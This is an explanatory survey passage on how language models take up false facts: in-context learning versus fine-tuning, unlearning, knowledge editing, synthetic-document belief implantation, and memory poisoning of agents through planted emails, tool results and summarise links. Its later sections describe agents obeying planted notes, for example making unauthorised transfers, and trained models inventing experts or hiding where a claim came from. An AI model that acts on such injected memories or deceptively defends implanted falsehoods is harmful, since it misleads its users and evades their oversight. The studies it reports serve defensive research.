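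### Do real language models use gradient descent?

An attention layer can imitate gradient descent, but the layers in a language model might not do so. This is the main objection in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023). Von Oswald and colleagues trained their models only on sets of examples in the same format as the test. Language models instead learn to continue ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples emerges during that training.

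Shen and colleagues compared the construction with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. In a model of that size, the construction requires the tables that produce the keys and queries to be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, and LLaMA-7B's tables have far fewer. This is probably the weakest of their arguments. As von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the tables have to match, and a model could also do the same arithmetic in rotated coordinates, where few of the entries would be zero.

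They also argue that the factor η/N depends on the number of examples, but the construction gives the layer a fixed value for it. In the small case above, the layer multiplied its total by 0.15, which is right for two examples. With 200 examples, the same value would make the step a hundred times too large. Softmax may reduce this problem, because its shares add up to one however many examples there are.

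The order of the examples is a more serious difficulty. Plain gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. When Shen and colleagues rearranged eight demonstrations, LLaMA's predictions changed noticeably, and changed more than they did under variants of gradient descent that can be sensitive to order. This counts against the claim that the model is running gradient descent on its demonstrations, but not against the rewriting by Dherin and colleagues, because the order of the text affects d and the rewriting includes that effect.

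Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA on the same one to eight demonstrations they had used in its prompt, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. The fine-tuned and prompted models had fewer of these tokens in common than two runs of the prompted model with the demonstrations in different orders. However, fine-tuned versions that differed in learning rate and length of training also had few in common with each other, so a small overlap doesn't by itself show that learning from the prompt differs from fine-tuning.

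The accuracy figures are more convincing. After fine-tuning on eight demonstrations, LLaMA scored 36 to 49 per cent on four classification tasks. It needed 512 to reach 65 to 75 per cent, about the same as it achieved with a few demonstrations in its prompt. Fine-tuning on only a handful of examples tends to make a model memorise them. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may instead recognise the task and rely on what it has already learned. Many of the early results on random labels also supported this explanation.

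They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. They could not test every part of the model where a hidden form of gradient descent might occur, and they admit that the claim may be too strong to be a fair target if it must hold for every language model and every task.

### The same facts, read and trained

What happens inside the model matters less if we only want to know how it will behave. To find that out, we can give one copy of a model some facts to read, train another copy on the same facts, and compare how they behave. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They used invented facts so that the model could not already know the answers.

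One set came from earlier research on the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" to fail to infer "B is A". It contained 3,600 training sentences about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the right name and three wrong ones.

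With the whole set in its context, Gemini chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero. Guessing among four names would give 25 per cent, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain the result. The model had learned in training which names tend to come at the end of sentences, and it chose those other celebrities' names whatever the description said.

The other sets replaced ordinary words with nonsense words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon".

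| What the model read or trained on | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities | Naming the person from the description | Context almost perfect, fine-tuning close to zero |
| 100 comparisons, each in ten sentences | Reversing the comparison | Context better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of linked statements | Drawing the conclusion | Fine-tuning above chance, context much better |
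| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | Reversing a stated relation | Fine-tuning above chance, context better |
| The same articles | Inferences about a category from a single stated fact | Hard for both, context hardly better |

The fine-tuned model could reverse some of the relations in the articles, which makes them an exception to the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues think this is because the facts supported one another. A model that has trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can also connect eagles with birds through wings. Planted falsehoods might support one another in the same way if they formed a consistent story, but unrelated wrong answers would not.

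The advantage of context also depends on the model. In a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning worked better than learning from context on some of the tests. The advantage also shrank when Lampinen and colleagues gave the fictional celebrities nonsense names, which considerably lowered Gemini's accuracy from context. On a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, context worked better with only a few examples, but adding more improved fine-tuning and hardly helped learning from context.

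### Why trained facts run in one direction

The reversal failure makes sense because a sentence in which the name comes first trains the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. When the sentence is in the context, the name and the description are both available, and the model can find either from the other.

This fits the findings of *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which examined training methods that reduce the reversal curse, such as hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. These methods helped only if the training made the model predict the name itself. Even then, the models' internal states suggested that they stored the forward and reversed versions of a fact as separate entries rather than as one.

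More computation while answering only partly solves the problem. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), which used the same celebrities, the fine-tuned model failed completely even with many attempts at each question. A model trained to reason before answering did better. It could propose a name and check whether that name led to the description, the direction it had learned. Its accuracy on a single attempt was still low, and putting the facts in the context worked best.

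The capitals would be a poor test of this, because any model already connects Sydney with Australia. But the same reasoning suggests how learning from the context and fine-tuning would differ. With the list in its context, a model could identify which country the list pairs with Osaka, or count how many of the answers are ports. After fine-tuning on the list, it might give Sydney as Australia's capital in every conversation, even without the list in its context, and still write elsewhere that Canberra is the seat of government.

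Fine-tuning can still have broad effects, as it did in the models trained on insecure code. Behavior can apparently spread in ways that facts often do not, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

### When the examples are wrong

Lampinen and colleagues used facts that were new to the model but did not contradict what it had already learned. False answers do contradict it, so learning from the context and training may compare differently for them. Fine-tuning worked better than demonstrations in the context on the flipped yes-or-no task mentioned earlier, so training can sometimes teach a rule that the context can't.

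Two papers from 2025 compare ways of using the same partly wrong demonstrations. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* compares a model that reads 16 demonstrations in its prompt with one that receives them as adapters, small sets of extra weights that another network produces from the text. When the researchers flipped the labels of two or four of the 16, the model with adapters lost less accuracy than the one that read the demonstrations. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, the model's weights stay fixed, but gradient descent adjusts the internal representation of the demonstrations before the model answers. This did better than just reading them, even when up to 75 per cent of the demonstrations had a wrong answer.

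Both papers test their researchers' own methods on errors scattered at random. Such errors partly cancel out when a method combines many examples, but a list in which every answer is wrong has no correct majority. When 75 per cent of the answers to four-option questions are wrong, and the wrong answers are spread evenly, the right option appears no more often than each of the others. The labels then carry no information, so most of the remaining accuracy must come from the model's prior. The results show that the way a method processes the same false examples can change how much harm they do, but they don't show that training protects a model from a consistent falsehood.

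### How far the equivalence goes

The comparison with training holds for the calculation behind each token. One can always describe the effect of a false list as a temporary change to the weights, and in small models built for number problems, that change is close to a step of gradient descent. Researchers haven't resolved whether large language models do anything similar, but the models' sensitivity to the order of examples suggests that it isn't plain gradient descent. The Bayesian account of how evidence accumulates doesn't depend on how this is resolved, because it describes how the model's answers change, not the arithmetic behind the change.

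Calling a pasted list "training" is misleading about how long its effects last and whom they reach, even when the mathematics behind the description is correct. The implied change exists only while the list is in the context, so it does not affect conversations without the list. The knowledge also differs, because a model can often use what it reads more flexibly than what it has trained on.

Extra training material can often remove this difference in flexibility, however. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training documents and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then fine-tuned Gemini on both the documents and this new material. On many of the tests, this worked as well as or better than reading the documents in context. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* reports that the method failed completely on new structures of knowledge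 that the extra material didn't cover. The method doesn't require the original documents to be true, so if a developer used it on a false article, the fine-tuned model could learn the consequences of the falsehood as well as the falsehood itself.

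## Can false answers be used to correct a deployed model?

People also teach models wrong answers for good reasons. A company may have to remove a customer's data from a model, a novelist may want a chatbot to stop reproducing a book, and a safety researcher may want a model to treat a false claim as true during a test, such as the claim that nobody is testing it. Retraining the model from scratch each time would cost too much, so researchers have tried giving it substitute answers, either by only putting them in the context or by using them to change the weights.

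### Forgetting with a wrong label

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, left the weights alone. They started with language models that they had fine-tuned on 25,000 labelled texts, such as reviews marked positive or negative. To make a model behave as if a particular review had never been among them, they wrote a prompt with three parts:

1. The review, with a different label from the one in the training data.
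2. Two to six other training examples with their correct labels.
3. The text that the model now has to label.

The wrong label is meant to lower the model's confidence, not to make it answer wrongly. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, and the wrong label should bring that confidence down to what it would have been without the training. The correct examples keep confidence from falling too far. When there were only two correct examples, it usually still fell too far.

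To check this, the researchers used a statistical test meant to distinguish a model that has "forgotten" an example from one that never trained on it. They set its false alarm rate to 1 per cent. If the forgetting were perfect, the test would also flag only 1 per cent of the forgotten examples. The table shows the results for a set of questions about short passages.

| Examples to forget | Caught, no unlearning | Caught, with unlearning | Accuracy, no unlearning | Accuracy, with unlearning |
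|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.41% | 1.83% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| 10 | 2.47% | 1.40% | 72.2% | 60.3% |

Ten wrong answers hid the examples fairly well but lowered accuracy by 12 points. The drop was smaller on some labelling tasks, and on Amazon reviews it was within 1 per cent. The method also hid examples better in 14 of 16 comparisons with gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make a model worse at them.

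Mislabelling the review itself worked better than repeating it with its correct label or mislabelling a different review. The models had between 560 million and 7 billion parameters, so even small models can react to a wrong label on an example they have trained on, although they mostly ignored flipped labels in earlier studies.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this tests classification rather than knowledge, and that producing incorrect outputs isn't true forgetting. The results in the table partly answer the first objection. The second is harder to answer, because the example is still in the weights and its influence returns when someone leaves out the prompt. The prompt must also contain the data somebody asked the company to delete, and Pawelczyk and colleagues worry that an attacker could extract it. They consider long deletion lists infeasible with this design,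 and suggest the method as a patch until the developer can release a retrained model.

### Replacing a fact for one conversation

In-context knowledge editing, which Zheng and others introduced in 2023, replaces a fact instead of hiding an example. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, the city it stands in, and Paris. If q is a question about the fact and e is the editing text, the edit succeeds when

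most probable answer to (e + q) = new object

where the plus sign means that e comes directly before q. The editing text states the new fact and usually includes a few demonstrations.

A good edit has to do more than change one answer. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three conditions, which for an edit that makes Sydney the capital of Australia would be:

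- **Reliability:** the model answers Sydney when someone asks for the capital.
- **Generality:** it also answers Sydney when someone rewords the question, or asks something that depends on the fact, such as where parliament sits.
- **Specificity:** its answers about unrelated things, such as the capital of France, stay exactly as they were.

The third condition distinguishes a correction from a list of 200 wrong capitals, which may well lead the model to get other capitals wrong too.

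Putting a correction in a model's context is editing only in a loose sense, because the old fact remains in the weights. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) reports that a small set of learned tokens can make a model disregard the edit and rely on its training again. It also reports detecting edits from only the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, which could help users who can't see that someone has edited their assistant's context. Some related methods train a separate model to handle questions about the edited facts, according to *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), but these don't change the original model either. Someone has to supply the correction again in each new conversation, however closely reading a context resembles training mathematically.

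### Making a model forget Harry Potter

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used only a prompt to try to make a Llama 2 chat model act as though it had never heard of Harry Potter. In one reply that the study counts as a success, the model denies knowing about a magical device for time travel but also calls the user Hermione and winks, which seems more like playing a game than being ignorant of the books.

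In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich changed a model's weights by fine-tuning it to give generic answers in place of ones that depend on the Harry Potter books.

| Start of the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter's two best friends are | Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger | a talking cat and a dragon |
| Ron and Hermione went | to the Gryffindor common room | to the park to play some basketball |
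| Who is Harry Potter? | the hero of J.K. Rowling's novels | a British actor, writer and director |

The new answers work in every conversation and need no prompt. But the last answer is false and stated confidently, whereas a model that had really forgotten the books might have answered "I don't know."

The forgetting was also incomplete, and *Who's Harry Potter?* itself claims only "approximate unlearning". *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) attacked the altered model and got it to name Sirius Black as Harry's godfather and Quidditch as his sport. Both answers meet the standard used in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which tested the model for remaining knowledge and gave a high score only for details that are unique to the books and absent from the question. The fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model answered ordinary questions but left at least some of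 the knowledge in place.

### Documents from a false world

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches the model a competing fact in much more detail. The fullest test of it comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, who worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and taught it one false fact at a time:

1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
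2. A language model wrote about 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, and then revised them. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, or 20 million in total.
3. They fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers compared this with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts that argued for the fact as convincingly as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds where the weights link a subject to an object and changes the link.

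The researchers then measured how deeply each model held the false fact by checking whether it used the fact in related work, kept asserting it when challenged, and represented it internally in a similar way to true facts. The 24 false facts were of four kinds.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held firmly, looked true internally |
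| Event before that date | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held firmly, often looked true internally |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held, distinguishable internally |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way, distinguishable internally |

### Using the fact, and defending it

On tasks related to a false fact, prompting did about as well as training on documents, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, and graded whether the answer fitted the false temperature or the true one. Models regularly used false facts they had been prompted with or trained on, except when the facts were egregiously false.

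The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, which they had in fact rejected. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then said that voters had defeated the amendment. The model trained on documents said that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, and kept defending this over several rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a test with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking also made almost no difference, and the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

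Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how weak prompting is. They put a false fact in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, asked about it, and told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The model's answers still matched the false fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations. In other tests, when its answers did follow a false fact from the prompt, they almost always cited the prompt as the source.

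The evidence from inside the models is less clear. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate true statements from false ones. It classed most of the false facts as true, whether they came from a prompt or from training. A stricter probe, also trained on examples of implanted facts, identified most of them but missed every false event from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe can identify a fact as implanted without the model disbelieving it. Their documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and the probe may have detected this.

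Sutradhar and Roger used a refinement of the logit lens to find the ten words that a model's internal state most strongly suggested, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among them. The average count was 0.534 after Qwen3-8B read a false fact in its prompt and 0.007 after it read a true one. For a model trained on documents about the false fact, the average was 0.006. This suggests that the prompted model registered the falsehood, which the first probe had not shown. But Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and a prompt written to persuade, while Sutradhar and Roger used a single bare sentence, so both results may be right.

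AlphaEdit's poor results may also be due more to the test than to the method. It was made for single edits that replace one object with another, such as changing France's capital from Paris to Rome, so Slocum and colleagues had to turn each clause of their descriptions into a separate edit.

Training on documents doesn't always change what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models expressed different sentiment when asked about these subjects directly, but their behavior on practical tasks did not change. Fine-tuning on politically slanted conversations did affect such tasks. The documents may have had no such effect because a fact about farming only gives a model a reason to act differently. Code for an oven, by contrast, needs a temperature, so a model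 that has learned a false one would write it into the code.

### Which falsehoods fail

With egregious facts, a model can hold a belief in one setting and not in another. The model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well how successful the training would be, with r² near 0.6 on most tests (1 would be a perfect prediction). This prior probability therefore matters in training as well as in the context. It would probably be easier to teach a model that Australia's capital is Sydney than that it is Osaka, because people make the Sydney mistake and the training data contains some examples of it.

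The model adopted most facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but egregiously false ones needed more. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but used it much less in related reasoning. This fits an earlier finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a model can use facts from its training more flexibly if it is also trained on rephrasings and consequences of those facts.

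Warnings in the training documents had little effect. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The model could identify the documents as false when asked, but training on them still implanted the false facts, except the egregious ones. In a prompt, by contrast, labelling answers as bad examples stopped Gemini from following them. Training with chats in which the system prompt told the model to pretend that the fact was true did prevent the belief. Without that prompt, the model went back to the truth, presumably because it had learned to play a part.

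Contrary evidence in the context can also weaken a trained falsehood. When a simulated web search returned a detailed true account, the models' belief in the false facts fell substantially. But a search result that supported the falsehood misled the original model about as strongly. Models seem to follow authoritative text in their context whether or not it is right.

### Side effects on honesty and accuracy

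Teaching a model one false fact can make it more likely to accept other false claims. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including an invented mineral called orrenite and an invented river, the Ondari. They measured the probability of "real" against "fictional", averaging the trained models' results over 25 models, each taught one false fact.

| Things asked about | Probability of "real", original model | Probability of "real", after one false fact |
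|---|---|---|
| Real things | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Invented things | 0.8% | 34.3% |
| Famous fiction, such as Hogwarts | 0.2% | 6.3% |

The models scored as well as before on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the damage.

A model can also bring up a taught falsehood when it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had impressive trial results and unanimous approval. The model could then mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag made this much rarer, though the models still raised the subject slightly more often than the original model did.

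The worst side effect for honesty may be that the model argues for the falsehood. Trained models invented experts and studies to support false facts and dismissed the true account as outdated. Slocum and colleagues also built scenarios in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the falsehood was subtle, or was a false event from before the model's cutoff, a model trained on it gave the false answer much more often in these scenarios than a model that was only pretending to believe it. The method is useful for corrections because it implants beliefs deeply, but this also makes its mistakes more dangerous.

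### What a user can do alone

A user can get an assistant to work with a substituted fact in an ordinary chat, sometimes thoroughly, but can't remove the original from the model. The assistant may drop the substitute as soon as someone questions it, and other users never see it. A change within the chat is often enough if the correction is true, such as a capital that has moved since training, because the user can put it in the prompt and the model is less likely to reject it. To change the model itself, the user would have to rely on the company to train on the conversation or a rating, which the user doesn't control.

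Some users, however, can change a model's weights as well as its context. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open model, and some companies let customers fine-tune a commercial one. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic chats, because the service didn't accept plain documents, and this worked best at implanting false facts in the largest model. Writing the documents for one fact cost them about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. Fine-tuning changes only the fine-tuned copy, and only the developer can correct the version that everyone else uses.

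A developer could also train the model to act more readily on facts placed in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned one model on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a marked field of the prompt. They then put new facts in the field. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B acted on such facts 9 per cent of the time before this training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. In a separate test with two rebuttals, a model trained this way kept to the false fact in 47 per cent of conversations, while the original model did so in 0.6 per cent. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the field raised its rate to 55 per cent, but such training also rewards a model for hiding where a claim came from. A 27-billion-parameter model usually followed the field but said that it was doing so, and acted on the fact without citing it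 at most 20 per cent of the time.

Sutradhar and Roger intend this for safety tests, not for deployed models. In a public assistant, anyone who could write in the field could give the model a false belief without further training, and the model would often defend it.

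## What carries over to later conversations?

An assistant with persistent memory can bring back a falsehood weeks after the conversation in which it first appeared. Three things have to happen before the falsehood changes a later answer:

1. The assistant writes it to memory. In ChatGPT and similar products, the model decides what to save and uses a memory tool to save it. In other systems a separate program, usually another language model, reads the conversation and extracts notes from it.
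2. The software retrieves the note in a later conversation. Some software adds every note to the context, while some adds only the notes closest in meaning to the user's new message, or has another model choose them.
3. The model uses the note in its reply or action. It could also ignore the note, for instance because it has nothing to do with the question.

A planted falsehood affects a later conversation only if the assistant writes it to memory, retrieves it and acts on it, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step. To use invented numbers, if an assistant writes 90 per cent of planted falsehoods to memory, retrieves 50 per cent of those in a later conversation and acts on 70 per cent of those, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 32 per cent. Each rate has to count only the falsehoods that got through the previous step. Headline figures often describe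 just one step, so they can be much higher than the overall rate.

However, a note only has to be stored once to have a chance of affecting each later conversation. With the same invented numbers, a stored note has a 35 per cent chance of affecting any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, its chance of affecting at least one of five is 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88 per cent. Multiplying by the 90 per cent chance that the note is stored gives about 80 per cent. Conversations with one user tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still well above the 32 per cent for a single conversation.

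### False memories about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three steps. Their attacker controls a document or web page that the user gives to the assistant, but can't see or edit the assistant's memory and takes no part in later conversations. The attacker tries to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand.

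The researchers combined ordinary documents with 700 such aims, 500 about the user's preferences, opinions or personal details and 200 about what an agent would do with its tools. A note counted as a success only if it had the meaning the attacker wanted. The table gives the results when the model saved its own notes and the later conversation was on a related subject.

| Model | Preferences: stored | Preferences: retrieved | Preferences: used | Actions: stored | Actions: retrieved | Actions: used |
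|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The last column is the source of the paper's claim that poisoned memories cause the intended actions in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations. The introduction calls this range a retrieval rate, but it measures how often retrieved memories were used, and only for related tasks.

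For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three rates for preferences gives about 50 per cent, half the headline figure of 99.8 per cent. The researchers' own end-to-end figures for related subjects range from 41.0 to 73.9 per cent for preferences and from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for actions, depending on the model. When the later conversation was about an unrelated subject, the software seldom retrieved the false note and the models seldom used it, so the end-to-end rate was at most 1 per cent for preferences and 5 per cent for actions.

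Claude's protection came almost entirely from not saving the planted notes. It often openly refused to save notes about actions, but once one was in its memory, Claude acted on it 60 per cent of the time. The software around a model also affected what the model saved. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false notes when the researchers gave it instructions and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. Claude remained fairly resistant to planted notes about actions even with more permissive software, so Pulipaka and colleagues suspect that its resistance comes partly from safety training.

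The researchers used automated search to optimise the text that produced the storage rates. With a simpler attack from earlier work, the two GPT models stored fewer than 5 per cent of the planted preferences and Claude stored none, but Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek still stored 62 to 79 per cent.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22, so the attacks can succeed outside the laboratory. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the results don't measure how often such attacks work in general.

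### What happens over many sessions

A single later conversation can't show whether a false note fades, spreads or keeps coming back. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, therefore gave agents 155 sequences of tasks, with a fresh context for each task and a memory shared across the sequence. The attacker controlled one result from one tool, such as the text of an email, and did nothing afterwards. The attacker might want the agent to keep mentioning a certain hotel favourably, or to keep making small unauthorised bank transfers, in later tasks.

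The main test ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems on 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. In the table, "Obeyed" means the agent did what the attacker wanted in a task after the one with the planted text. The last two columns show results for planted text that another model had rewritten to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Obeyed, share of later tasks | Obeyed at least once, share of sequences | Optimised text: later tasks | Optimised text: sequences |
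|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Four of the systems stored nearly everything, but the later effects differed by a factor of almost three. Much of the difference comes from what each system returns to the model. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session, but its search returns short statements about how people and things are related, which can leave out the planted instruction. A-MEM searches notes that may contain much of the original text.

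In Letta, the share of tasks affected is nearly as high as the share of sequences affected. An entry apparently tends either to have no effect or to keep affecting tasks for the rest of the sequence. This fits Letta's design, which puts a block of "core" memory into every context without a search.

The falsehood also spread within memory. When an agent acts on a planted note, the record of that task can become a new note with the same content. Of the tasks that retrieved the falsehood, 18 to 40 per cent retrieved at least one such copy with the original text, and 37 to 63 per cent did with the optimised text, depending on the system. Yang and colleagues suggest that several notes with the same content may make an instruction look like an established rule.

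The effect usually weakened with time. In sequences that mixed four kinds of work, the share of affected tasks fell as the planted text got older, except in Letta, where it stayed at about 15 per cent. The effect was weaker still when the memory already held around 50 harmless conversations. The agents then obeyed the planted text in at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But with Memora they still obeyed it at least once in 45 per cent of the sequences, because a small chance in each task adds up over many tasks.

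An assistant that someone has used for months has a full memory, so the lower figures are probably closer to ordinary use. The agents still completed most of their legitimate tasks, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

### The same model with two kinds of memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison especially clear because it tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. As in the other studies, the attacker could influence only outside material that the agent read.

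False answers can get into an agent's memory if the text containing them tells the agent to save something, or if the agent's system prompt tells it to save whatever seems relevant. They can also get in when the software condenses a long conversation into notes, a process called compaction, or when the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

The study lists nine weaknesses that make this possible. Some are in the model, which doesn't reliably track where a statement came from. Others are in vague system prompts and in software that saves notes without checking them. The study derives six classes of attack from these weaknesses.

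| Class of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on, if written | HERMES: written | HERMES: acted on, if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
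| False step in a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for HERMES. HERMES saves to memory more readily, and it puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it. An agent that remembers more is more useful for long projects, but in this comparison it was also much easier to mislead.

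A wrong capital city written as a simple statement would be a plausible false fact. OpenClaw wrote few of these to memory and rarely acted on them, for an overall rate of about 0.5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for HERMES. But the false facts in the study concerned things like company procedures, which an agent can't check against its training as it can check that Canberra is Australia's capital.

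### Is one entry enough?

A single entry is often enough to plant a false claim about the user in memory. The attacks in *Hidden in Memory* aimed to store a single memory, and those in *MemoryDojo* started from a single tool result. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent one misleading email or calendar invitation to each of five kinds of office agent, with four different models. The agents stored about 98 per cent of the planted claims, and these claims changed their actions about 60 per cent of the time. By contrast, the jailbreaks that Anil and colleagues studied needed a hundred or more examples to work reliably.

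Memory needs fewer entries for two reasons. First, the software selects notes that are relevant to the new question, whereas most lines in a list of 200 capitals have nothing to do with Australia. Second, most of the planted claims are about things the model couldn't have learned in training, such as which drinks a particular user likes or whether a colleague has a new email address, so there is no strong prior to overcome.

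Sutradhar and Roger found that Qwen3-8B rarely stood by a false fact about the world from its system prompt when challenged. A model would probably abandon a memory note that gives Sydney as Australia's capital just as readily. A note that the user wants to see Sydney given as the capital might work better, because it is a claim about the user. The memory studies don't test this directly, since they mostly planted preferences, instructions and workplace facts.

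Repeating a false claim can still help get it into memory. In HERMES, repeated claims were the most likely of the six classes to be saved, presumably because the software treated repetition as a sign of importance when it condensed the conversation. But the claim may be saved as one short note, so it need not be repeated afterwards. Torres and colleagues describe an earlier attack that did require hundreds of copies in memory, and point out that software that removes duplicates would stop that attack.

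According to *MemPoison* (2026), some harm appears only when the software retrieves several records together, each of which would look acceptable alone. The attack depends on which records appear together, not on flooding the context with them.

A user who plants wrong answers about capital cities in their own assistant's memory doesn't directly mislead anyone else, but the assistant may repeat the errors in emails and documents that other people read. Dash and colleagues don't cover memory stores shared by several people, where one entry could affect a whole team.

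### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant a promotional memory. The companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and they came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One was a security vendor.

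Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive requests also included whole passages of advertising to remember. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, advertised as a way to get more mentions from AI assistants.

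These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone later received a biased recommendation. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behavior. But the laboratory results make it plausible that some attempts succeeded. In *Hidden in Memory*, commercial aims were among the easiest to plant.

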